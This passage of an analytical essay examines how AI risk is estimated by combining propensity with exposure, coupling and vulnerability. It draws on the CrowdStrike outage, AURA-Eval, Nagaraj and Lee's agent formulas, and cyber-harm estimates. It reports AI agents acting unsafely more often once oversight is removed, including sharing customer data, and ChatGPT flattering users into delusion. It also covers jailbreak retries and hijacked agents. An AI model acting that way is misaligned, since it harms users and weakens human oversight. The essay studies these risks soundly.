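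Shared failures also weaken the rule of three. If nobody tested the second model on a day with the trigger, 10,000 clean runs would provide little more evidence about that fault than a single clean run.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when ChatGPT became excessively flattering and, according to Platformer, pushed users into "harmful spirals of delusion". A change to a popular model can affect millions of people within days, whereas a flattering human adviser affects only their own clients. But corrections spread just as quickly. OpenAI's October update changed the default model for everyone. Retraining thousands of human advisers would take much longer.

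Users also differ in risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, a general chatbot with ten million users would have 15,000 users showing these signs. A companion app for lonely people might have only one million users, but if 2% of them showed the same signs, it would have 20,000. Ranking the two products by total users would wrongly put the chatbot first for this harm.

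One malicious user is enough to cause some harms. Jones and colleagues point out that even a single failure can be catastrophic in high-stakes cases, and a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt to get weapon instructions has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 independent attempts and 99% after 5,000. A model with a few hundred users could therefore be very dangerous if one of them were such an attacker, and a legal threshold based on user numbers would not cover it.

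A service with more users is more likely to have one with both the intention and the skill to use weapon instructions. If one person in ten million fit that description, a service with 1.2 billion users would have about 120 such people, while a random group of 1,000 would probably have none. But people who want a weapon don't choose their chatbot at random, and if only one small service would answer them, they would go there. That service's developer would learn more from checking who its users are than from counting them.

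## Coupling to critical systems and the vulnerability of those who depend on them

Counting users also misses people who never use an AI system but depend on someone who does. Suppose a dozen people at a pharmacy wholesaler use an AI system to plan deliveries. If the system stops working, patients at several hundred pharmacies may be without their medicine by the next afternoon.

### Tight and loose coupling

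The sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished tight from loose coupling in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about disasters at nuclear plants, chemical works and similar installations. A tightly coupled system has little slack between its parts. Steps have to follow quickly and in a fixed order, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order or find a substitute. A power grid is tightly coupled because supply has to match demand from second to second. A university is loosely coupled because if a lecturer is ill, one class is postponed and the other departments carry on.

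Coupling is the degree to which other systems depend on an AI system, and it can be tight or loose. Pharmacies that keep a week's stock are loosely coupled to their wholesaler's AI planning system. They would be tightly coupled to it if they relied on two deliveries a day, even though the model and its dozen users would be the same.

Reach differs from coupling because it counts users whom a fault may affect separately. A chatbot that gives recipes to ten million people has enormous reach, but one user's ruined dinner doesn't ruin another's. Even when many copies of a model fail together, the harm may not spread beyond their users. Vulnerability is how much harm each person or system suffers. A late medicine delivery annoys a patient with hay fever, but it may put a patient who has run out of insulin in hospital.

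A simple model shows why small changes in coupling can matter a great deal. Suppose each system that fails brings down R others on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on:

total failures = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

One initial failure leads to two failures in total when R is 0.5, five when R is 0.8, and ten when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the failures may continue until someone stops them or no systems are left. The formula simplifies real networks, where some systems matter far more than others and several may depend on the same one. But it explains why a backup supplier or a week's stock can prevent much more damage than its share of the network would suggest.

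### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update made the software look for a 21st input when it had received only 20. The software read past the end of its data, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the fix, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

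Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations. In Australia alone, the outage severely disrupted banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications and cost more than A$1 billion, according to *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025).

CrowdStrike's software had such deep access to Windows that a faulty file could crash the whole computer, and the update reached millions of machines before anyone noticed the problem. There was no attack, and the software had none of the dangerous abilities that capability evaluations look for. The crashes did so much harm because airlines, banks and hospitals needed those computers to work. If the same update had gone to 8.5 million home computers used for games, it would mostly have interrupted people's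 leisure.

Those who depended on the software also differed in vulnerability. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its rivals recovered much sooner.

The example has limits as a guide to AI. Causing such an outage deliberately would have taken considerable skill, so capability still matters for attacks. A crashed computer is also easy to notice, whereas an AI system that gives slightly wrong answers may keep running, and other systems may use those answers for weeks.

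### Do agents take more care when more depends on them?

An AI agent can itself affect how far a failure spreads, because it often has to decide whether to go ahead with an action. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, tested whether agents adjust to what is at stake. They began with 157 records of agents using tools, none involving an attacker. They then edited the records to change one feature of the situation at a time while keeping the user's request and the agent's earlier steps the same. Six of the features concern risk:

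- how harmful the action is in itself
- its scale
- how sensitive or defenceless the target is
- system dependency
- oversight
- whether anyone can reverse the damage

Shang and colleagues distinguish between an action's scale and its system dependency. Scale is the number of people, files or services the action touches directly. System dependency is how much else relies on what it touches. An agent that edits a company-wide email template changes a single file, but many teams use that file. An agent that emails every employee touches thousands of people, but perhaps nothing depends on the message. The distinction between reach and coupling is the same, but it applies to a whole deployment rather than a single action.

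Each model received a record up to the critical moment and wrote its next thought and action. Three language models then voted on whether the action was safe. The test covered 20 models and 1,249 such records. The most capable models acted unsafely 5% to 7% of the time when they could fulfil the request safely, and 27% to 40% of the time when they couldn't and should have refused, asked first or proposed something else.

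In scenarios with no safe way to comply, agents acted unsafely most often after edits to oversight (60% on average) and scale (57%), and less often after edits to system dependency. These rates alone don't show the effect of the edits, because agents may already have acted unsafely in some of the original scenarios. Shang and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which an agent had acted safely before the edit. Removing oversight led to unsafe action in 45 of 86 such cases (52%), and increasing the scale did so in 14 of 78 (18%). Much of the 57% for scale probably comes from scenarios that were already difficult before the edit.

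In one scenario, a user asks the agent to share a file of customers' names, emails and phone numbers with an outside marketing agency. Eight of nine models held back at first. All nine shared the file once the scenario was edited to remove oversight, with the user approving the sharing in advance and then becoming unavailable. However, the edited request also calls the contents "standard marketing contact info", and most of the models repeated that description in their reasoning, so the missing oversight may not be the only cause.

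AURA-Eval tests one decision at a time, so it can't show how mistakes build up over a long task. In a five-model version of the judging panel, the judges' safety labels matched people's labels 79% of the time. AURA-Eval measures propensity, since it records how an agent responds when a scenario describes a dependency. It can't measure how many teams in a real company use the template, and an agent can't take those teams into account if nobody has told it about them.

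### What is known about AI failures in critical infrastructure

Operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals often don't have a full list of their dependencies either. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed what researchers know about advanced AI in such infrastructure. The team works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It kept 226 sources, mostly published between 2015 and January 2026, and sorted them by five dimensions of risk:

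| Dimension | Question | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What new attacks and defences does AI make possible? | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | How can attackers get in through data, models and suppliers? | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | How do failures spread between systems? | 23 |
| Control authority | Who or what controls the outcome when something goes wrong? | 40 |
| Response capacity | Can organisations detect a failure, contain it and recover? | 35 |

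About 70% of the sources concern capabilities and only 10% concern the spread of failures, the dimension closest to coupling (a source can count under several dimensions). Thapa and colleagues caution that these numbers reflect what people have written about, not how often incidents happen. They attribute the shortage of sources on spreading failures to how hard it is to observe AI failures that cross sectors.

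They illustrate the five dimensions with an imaginary electricity company whose AI assistant helps staff diagnose faults. An attacker alters a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching operation. A tired, rushed operator accepts it. The operation adds stress to neighbouring systems, and other automated tools reuse the wrong information, which delays the repair. A test of the assistant might catch the bad recommendation, but it wouldn't show which other tools read the assistant's output or how much spare capacity the neighbouring systems had that day.

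Engineers already study how infrastructure fails when systems share cables, data or a location. In their review, Thapa and colleagues argue that AI adds connections in software. Several operators may rely on the same model, so a compromised version could reach all of them at once. Automated protective systems may react to one another and make a disturbance worse. Software can also spread a failure faster than staff can respond, whereas physical failures may take hours to spread. These mechanisms are plausible, and the CrowdStrike outage shows that a fault in ordinary software can disrupt many sectors at once. But Thapa and colleagues describe the evidence for AI as sparse, and it would be premature to put a number on R.

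The review also identifies a gap between research and practice in each dimension. Researchers measure attackers' gains in controlled conditions, but in practice defenders have to wait for approvals. They often assume they can inspect a model and its data, which operators who buy from a vendor usually can't. They test systems with clear boundaries, whereas real infrastructure in different sectors shares suppliers and models. They treat human oversight as a feature of the design, but it works only if an operator has the time, information and authority to overrule the AI. Prototypes are designed for organizations with expert staff and established procedures, which many operators lack.

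The review sets out six research problems, of which keeping track of AI components is the most relevant to measuring coupling. Operators would need a record of which models, data sources and services they depend on, who can change them and how to remove them. Tools for these inventories exist but are immature, and a list of suppliers would still not show how quickly a failure spreads.

Thapa and colleagues suggest measuring the time from the start of a failure until someone contains it, including the minutes staff spend checking the alarm and getting approval. This measure fits Perrow's distinction between tight and loose coupling well. If a bad instruction reaches the next system in ten minutes and staff need thirty to stop it, the two systems are tightly coupled in practice. The operator could respond faster or hold the AI's instructions for an hour before they take effect, though such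 a delay would work only for tasks like maintenance planning, not for balancing a grid.

### Vulnerability by country

Once a failure has spread, the harm depends on the people and organisations it reaches. Gandhi and colleagues adapt the indicator approach used in disaster research to AI and apply it to whole countries. They sort indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity (longer-term policies that reduce the risk). Their prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. For cyberattacks, the indicators include reliance on digital services, the number of security professionals and how quickly organisations install security updates. For chemical and biological attacks, they include hospital capacity, stocks of medicines and training for emergency crews.

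The researchers tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. In the survey they used, 30.5% of Australian businesses with at least ten employees had experienced a cyber incident, compared with an OECD average of 19.5%. Australia is in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, but only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024, a weakness that an assessor using only the index would have missed.

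Gandhi and colleagues had trouble finding recent data, and some of their substitutes are weak. They use the number of software developers on GitHub to indicate the supply of security professionals, for example. They had no baseline for judging whether Australia's results were good enough, and they didn't combine the indicators into a score. A national average may also hide the places that matter most, such as a remote region with one small hospital in a country that has plenty of hospital beds overall.

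They mention CrowdStrike as a sign of how much Australia depends on foreign technology companies, but none of their indicators measures dependence on a single supplier. The nearest is internet use, at 97%. That figure would be the same if Australian companies had spread their business across ten security firms, but a faulty update from one of those firms would have done far less damage. The prototype also covers only deliberate attacks, not accidents like CrowdStrike's.

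### From a hazard to severe harm

The same financial loss can do much more harm to a smaller economy. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026), a paper led by the African research programme ILINA, criticises developers such as OpenAI for defining severe economic harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of the United Kingdom's GDP but more than 150% of Kenya's. The paper proposes a threshold of 5% of a country's GDP, about $180 billion for the UK and $6.5 billion for Kenya. The death or grave injury of thousands of people would also meet the threshold.

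They distinguish infrastructure that is critical in itself, such as emergency care, from infrastructure that is critical because other systems depend on it. They argue that many African systems are both and have fewer reserves. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, below the World Health Organization's threshold of 4.45 for universal health coverage.

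Ireri and colleagues work through one case in terms of hazard, vulnerability and exposure: the malaria eradication campaign that the World Health Organization began in 1955. The campaign used much the same methods everywhere, and it succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The hazard was the same across regions, but African health systems were weaker, and many places there had both widespread malaria and little health care. Ireri and colleagues conclude that the campaign's planners concentrated too much on the disease and too little on the conditions in which people encountered it.

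They only sketch an equivalent for AI, but their figures are enough to fill in the steps. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Suppose such a tool, trained mostly on patients from elsewhere, mistakes the first cases of an outbreak for a common illness. Because many clinics use it, they make the same mistake in the same week. The few nurses on duty have no time to question the advice, and power cuts delay the laboratory tests that would correct it. The health ministry then learns of the outbreak only after it has spread to several cities.

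This would count as severe under the paper's definition only if the harm came suddenly and would not have happened without AI. The second condition is hard to establish because clinics with so few staff also miss outbreaks without the tool. The tool might catch more cases than it misses. An evaluator would have to compare it with the care patients would otherwise receive, but the data may not exist, since only about 1% of global health data comes from African countries. Ireri and colleagues suggest asking local health and infrastructure experts to fill the gaps. They also warn that a detailed local study may arrive too late to affect the decision to deploy.

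### Vulnerability by sector

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, relies mainly on expert judgment. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Their ratings included how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk.

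The survey's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines vulnerability as a combination of exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how far people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems", and sensitivity is how much harm they would suffer if the hazard occurred. This definition of vulnerability therefore covers much of what others call exposure, including coupling.

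Information, finance and national security ranked highest across most risks. The experts rated finance as highly vulnerable to fraud, security flaws in AI and failures of AI systems. For health care, they were most concerned about privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Hotels and restaurants, the arts, and farming and manufacturing scored lower, which MIT attributes to their lower use of AI. These scores could go out of date quickly if these sectors adopt more AI. A low score also doesn't mean that a farm could cope well if an AI system it relied on failed.

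Combining exposure with sensitivity makes such scores hard to act on. Suppose a bank uses AI everywhere but has good backups, while a small clinic uses it for one task and has none. Both might score 3 out of 5, although the clinic needs a backup and the bank may need nothing. Broad sectors cause a similar problem. The survey puts utilities in the same sector as shops, warehouses and transport, so the electricity grid gets the same score as clothes shops. The experts also agreed least about the sectors in the middle of the ranking.

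Saeri and colleagues warn that their estimates of catastrophic harm summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The same caution applies to the sector ratings. Experts can recognise that banks depend heavily on computers, but few can know which banks could still pay wages if a particular model went down.

A company can find out more directly through exercises in which operators work without their AI systems, as Thapa and colleagues recommend. The pharmacy wholesaler could switch off its planning system for an afternoon, then record which deliveries were late, how long staff took to plan by hand and which pharmacies ran short. This would measure the effect of losing the system, but not of getting wrong answers from it. To study wrong answers, the wholesaler could plant mistakes in a copy of its delivery plan and see how far they got before someone noticed. It would still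 need the pharmacies' help to learn which patients could not wait another day.

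## Formulas that combine propensity with exposure

Suppose two companies each run an AI agent. Deployment A misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, and deployment B only once in 100,000. But B makes many more runs, and each failure costs more. Multiplying the numbers gives the expected harm:

| | Misbehaviour | Runs per day | Events per day | Cost per event | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
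| A | 1 in 1,000 runs | 10,000 | 10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| B | 1 in 100,000 runs | 10 million | 100 | $10,000 | $1 million |

B misbehaves a hundredth as often as A but has a thousand times the expected harm. To match A through better behaviour alone, B would have to misbehave no more than once in 100 million runs. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 300 million test runs with no misbehaviour. The company could instead limit the damage each run can do. If no event could cost more than $100, B's expected harm would fall to at most $10,000 a day without any change to the model.

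The arithmetic is easy once the numbers are known. The formulas proposed for real systems differ in which quantities they multiply and where the numbers come from.

### From a test score to a yearly cost

Most safety benchmarks supply only a failure rate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They suggest weighting each rate by how often people make the kind of request it covers:

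calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, and the prevalence is the share of real queries of that kind. In tests, Claude 3 Haiku refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content and 80.6% of requests about violence and extremism, so it did slightly better on sexual content. But in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations, sexual content made up 5.9% of queries and violence and extremism only 0.8%. The formula therefore gives about 90 harmful answers per 10,000 queries for sexual content and 15 for violence and extremism. (The paper's own table lists other figures for these two categories, which do not follow from its formula.)

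To get from events to harm, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations might cost a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users:

expected yearly liability = F × J × E × N × L

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Chance that a jailbreak gets GPT-4 Turbo to violate copyright | 0.6% | HarmBench, a safety benchmark |
| J | Share of queries that attempt this | 1% | WildChat |
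| E | Chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit | 0.2% | US lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
| N | Queries per year | 3.65 million | Usage estimates |
| L | Damages per lawsuit | $31,591 | 202 US court awards |

The product is about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten and report $10,000, which they offer only as an illustration.

J and L are less reliable than they look. Nobody knows what share of jailbreaks concern copyright, so J is the share of queries that show any well-known jailbreak pattern. L is a geometric mean, which describes a typical award, but an expected loss requires the ordinary mean, which a few very large awards can make much higher. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, as the paper's figures suggest, the ordinary mean is about 13 times as large as L, and the expected liability is closer to $180,000.

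Yu and colleagues also compared how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about a suicide attempt that caused an injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT has about 46,200 such conversations a month and Claude about 2,300. After they weighted the results by severity and by how far the answers fell short, GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's. A benchmark that reported only the failure rate would have shown a tie. The estimate assumes that teenagers who seek this kind of help are split among chatbots in the same proportions as other users.

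### What an agent can reach and what anyone can undo

A formula for agents also has to cover what they can reach and whether anyone can reverse their actions. Banks use a formula with a similar structure to estimate the expected loss on a loan, multiplying the probability of default, the share of the debt they would not recover and the amount owed. If a $100,000 loan has a 2% chance of default and the bank would not recover 40% of the debt after a default, the expected loss is $800.

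Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this formula to agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. Their version is

expected harm = PHA × SGH × BR

PHA is the probability of harmful action, meaning the chance of at least one harmful action in an episode such as a customer session. It follows the earlier formula for at least one event, with h as the chance at each step and T as the number of steps:

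PHA = 1 − (1 − h)^T

In their simulation, h is 0.4% and T is 12, so PHA is 4.7%. With 24 steps it would be 9.2%, slightly less than double. (The paper wrongly describes the increase as more than proportional.)

SGH is the severity given harm. It equals the size of the damage times the share that nobody manages to undo:

SGH = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

Here ψ is the chance that someone detects the action in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then reverse it. If a payments company's staff notice 90% of wrong transfers in time and can reverse 80% of those, ψ is 72%, and 28% of the damage remains.

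BR is the blast radius, the number of records, accounts or dollars within the agent's reach. Borrowers in trouble tend to draw on their unused credit, so banks count part of it as money owed. Nagaraj and Lee treat unused permissions the same way, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can use access that the agent never needed. Suppose an agent normally handles 1,000 customer records but has permission to delete two million. If an attack would use a tenth of the unused access, the blast radius is about 201,000 records.

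Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and say that estimating real ones is the central open problem. They also doubt that the answer should be a single sum. There is no agreed way to convert lost money, exposed records and broken rules into a common unit, and a financial reserve can cover bad loans but not irreversible harm. They therefore calculate which combinations of safeguards keep each kind of harm within its own limit. They argue that companies should make the worst irreversible actions impossible instead of pricing them.

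### Misuse and the form of release

When a person misuses a model, the intention to cause harm comes from the person. The model's own rate of misbehaviour then matters less than how many people try to misuse it and how much it helps them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate this harm as

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attacks attempted in a year, P is the chance that an attack succeeds, and h is the harm from a successful one. They apply the formula to ten kinds of cyberattack and estimate how much harm AI would add to each. For phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion a year. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 16 million attempts, of which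 12% would succeed, adding $19.2 billion of harm a year.

The ten kinds of attack add up to $67.9 billion of extra harm a year if the model is available to the public through an API, a connection that lets customers' software use the model. For other forms of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure scalar, which compares each form with the public API:

| Form of release | Exposure scalar | Extra harm per year |
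|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The scalar for vetted customers varies because a state-backed group can pose as a legitimate business much more easily than a lone scammer. The formula has no term for propensity, so a model's readiness to refuse harmful requests affects the result only through the scalars.

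Anterola and colleagues start from a published estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among the ten kinds of attack. They set the exposure scalars themselves, without citing a source, and describe them as targets for future audits.

This is a serious weakness because the scalars affect the result more than anything else. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts. For a model that never completed it, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion. The capability evidence raises the estimate by about a third, while the choice of how to release the model changes it more than 400-fold. If someone had measured the scalars, this would be strong evidence for paying attention to exposure, but the large effect of release is an assumption built into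 the calculation. Anterola and colleagues are confident only that a public API would exceed their reference level of $1 billion a year. That conclusion holds across the whole range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime.

### Keeping an isolated model from scoring zero

Multiplying by an exposure of zero makes even the most capable model look harmless. This is correct while the model stays isolated, but its developer could connect it to other systems in an afternoon. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to solve this problem with a score for the models that AI companies use internally:

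Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power that went into training the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. A is its autonomy and R its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Mehta's example is an imaginary research agent with 400 users inside a company. Its output also feeds into systems that customers use, which raises its reach:

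3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company has only partly disclosed the agent's tools, so Mehta uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. The score doubles to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the strictest category. Using the upper ends gives companies a reason to disclose more.

For models above a capability threshold, Mehta sets a minimum value for R, but the paper doesn't specify that minimum. If it were 0.05, the same agent in complete isolation would score about 1 × 10²⁵ instead of zero. Among isolated models, the score would then depend only on computing power and autonomy, making it closer to a capability measure. A model with no tools could have an autonomy (A) of 0, and it would still score zero unless A had a minimum too.

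Because A and R are relative to the rest of the industry, a model's score can fall when a competitor deploys something bigger, even though the model can still affect as many people. The score also doesn't estimate harm. Mehta measures behaviour separately, with a robustness score from 0 to 1, and either score can trigger stricter controls. The imaginary agent scores 0.62 on robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. Keeping the scores separate prevents a company from using a small reach to excuse bad behaviour, which it could do if the scores were multiplied.

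### Adding ratings and modelling scenarios

Some proposals avoid zeros by adding. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 kinds of failure. They rate the likelihood L and the impact I of each kind from 0 to 5 and convert the product into a number between 0 and 1:

U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

The constant k controls how quickly the score rises. The method then takes a weighted sum of U and five other ratings: the sensitivity of the setting, the level of regulation, technical weaknesses, exposure, and the risk that remains after safeguards. A system with wide external reach gets an exposure rating of 0.8 to 0.9, and a sandboxed system gets a lower one.

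As in the disaster indices, the ratings are added, so a high rating on one item can make up for a low rating on another. If exposure had a weight of 10%, cutting a system's exposure rating from 0.9 to 0 would lower its total by only 0.09, even if the system could no longer reach anyone. Exposure is also counted twice, because Muhammad and colleagues base likelihood on the number of reported incidents, and widely used systems generate more reports even if they fail no more often per use.

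Another problem is that the conversion to U gives serious and very serious risks similar scores, although Muhammad and colleagues intend it to make severe risks stand out. The curve flattens at the top. If k is 4 and the ratings are rescaled so that the largest product is 1, raising the product from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.25 to U, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds only 0.16.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, models specific scenarios instead of rating systems. Murray and colleagues published its six-step method in 2025, and Anterola and colleagues summarise and partly follow it. Analysts define a scenario with an attacker, a target and a method, then divide the attack into stages. They estimate the harm without AI, pick a test whose scores indicate how useful a model would be, and estimate how much a model with a given score would change each number in that estimate. Finally, they combine the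 results.

For an attack to succeed, every stage must succeed, so the analysts multiply the stages. In one scenario, criminals break into a company's network and hold its data to ransom. The first stage, finding a target, always succeeds. The other seven have chances between 50% and 90%:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 8.4%

Each chance is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded, so multiplying the chances is exact even though the stages depend on one another. If attackers can choose between two routes at some stage, the analysts calculate the chance that at least one works. For example, if the routes have chances of 40% and 30%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%.

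Scenario models let a reader see which stage of an attack the AI model helps with and dispute individual numbers. However, they take more work and cover only attacks that somebody has thought of. Estimates of the same quantity can also differ widely. Anterola and colleagues point out that this is true of the 8.4% and Mythos Preview's 60% success rate in the simulated attack, which are roughly sevenfold apart. They used the 60% and got a total of $67.9 billion; with the 8.4%, it would have been about $52 billion. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to calculate any total.

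### When more access changes behaviour

The opening example treated behaviour, runs and cost as separate facts. But a model with more tools has more ways to misbehave, and its mistakes also cost more. Suppose that 20% of deployment B's runs have broad access to the company's systems and could do $40,000 of damage each, while the others could do $2,500. The average potential damage per run is still $10,000, and the average rate of misbehaviour is still one in 100,000. The expected harm now depends on which runs go wrong:

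| How access affects behaviour | Events per day with narrow access | Events per day with broad access | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 80 | 20 | $1 million |
| More misbehaviour with broad access | 40 | 60 | $2.5 million |
| Less misbehaviour with broad access | 96 | 4 | $400,000 |

Every row has 100 events a day, and multiplying the averages gives $1 million each time. Multiplication would give the right answer if the company used the average cost of the events that happen, which is $25,000 in the second row. Before deployment, though, the company has no events to average and can only estimate how much damage a typical run could do.

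The company could instead test the model separately with narrow and broad access, multiply propensity by exposure within each group, and add the results. This works well for two groups, but ten levels of access and ten kinds of task would make 100 groups, many with too few test runs to detect a rare failure.

An attack can change every factor at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 500,000 customer sessions, 3% come under attack, which makes harmful actions more likely at each step and harder to reverse, and gives the agent a larger blast radius. Multiplying the average of each factor gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average is $1,775. Attacked sessions make up 98% of the worst 1%. The size of the error depends on the numbers they chose, but multiplying averages always gives too low a result when the factors rise together.

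Deployments with the same expected loss per agent can need different reserves. Nagaraj and Lee also calculated the reserve per agent that would cover losses in 99% of cases. It was $2,245 for a single agent, $153 for each of 256 independent agents and $782 for each of 256 agents that share a model. The expected loss per agent was the same in all three deployments. Agents that share a model need about five times the reserve of independent ones because their failures tend to coincide.

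### Cox's objections to multiplying

Older fields have had this argument before. After the attacks of September 2001, US officials assessed the risk of terrorism to bridges, power plants and other sites with the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability the chance that it succeeds, and consequence the resulting loss. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula in the journal *Risk Analysis*. He objected that it ignores correlations between the factors, as in the example of broad access. He also argued that risks calculated this way can't be added together, that they are a poor guide to spending on defence, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous.

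All of these objections apply to the AI formulas. Anterola and colleagues add up ten kinds of cyberattack, but criminals often use passwords stolen in one kind to carry out another, so the total may count some harm twice. They acknowledge this and suggest modeling how the attacks lead to one another. Expected harm also doesn't show where the next dollar would do the most good. Deployment B has a thousand times A's expected harm, but if $100 a day would prevent all of A's harm and only 0.01% of B's, it would prevent $1,000 of harm at A and $100 at B. Attackers may also adapt. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's models, better detection leads them to concentrate on irreversible actions.

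The subjectivity is worst when the factors are ratings. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), for instance, rates an agent's autonomy from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The ratings are in a sensible order, but multiplying them treats level 4 as twice as autonomous as level 2, and the scale gives no basis for that.

Multiplying ratings can even put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company rates the number of events per day as 1 for one event, 2 for ten, 3 for 100 and so on up to 5 for 10,000. It rates the cost of an event as 1 for $100, 2 for $1,000 and 3 for $10,000. A system with 10,000 events at $100 each scores 5 × 1 = 5, and one with 100 events at $1,000 each scores 3 × 2 = 6. The second system has the higher score but a tenth of the expected harm. Cox showed in another 2008 article that risk matrices, the coloured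 grids of likelihood and severity that many organisations use, can also rank risks in the wrong order.

In this example, the company should add the ratings. Each step on either scale multiplies the quantity by ten, so adding steps amounts to multiplying the quantities, and the scores become 6 and 5, which is the correct order. But adding works only if the steps are defined this way. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

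Multiplication also compounds errors. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, a product of three factors could be wrong by a factor of 27, and a product of five, as in the copyright estimate, by a factor of 243. CORTEX simulates uncertainty, but it varies likelihood and impact by at most 10%, far less than the sevenfold gap between two estimates of the probability that a cyberattack succeeds.

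Yu and colleagues reply that the same criticism applies to nuclear power and aviation, where engineers also know that their risk estimates are incomplete. They use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk, then add safety margins. The opening example shows why this can work. Suppose all six numbers are wrong by a factor of three, with each of B's too high and each of A's too low. The ratio of B's expected harm to A's shrinks by a factor of 729, from 1,000 to about 1.4, so B's is still greater. If the estimated ratio had been only five, two such errors would have reversed the order.

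## What safety frameworks, codes and laws ask developers to measure

EU and US laws now require developers of the most advanced models to collect some of the figures needed to estimate expected harm, and developers have promised in their own policies to collect others. Many of these documents include exposure, but mostly as something to describe rather than measure. What a company may do with a model still depends mainly on the model's capabilities.

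### The EU Code's list

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the fullest official list of things for developers to look at. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones on the EU market. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies.

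Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk. It has 14 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and 10 propensities, such as a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals. It also has 13 "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", which cover much more than affordances in the narrow sense:

| What the items concern | Items on the list |
|---|---|
| Affordances | Access to tools, computing power and physical systems, including critical infrastructure; level of human oversight |
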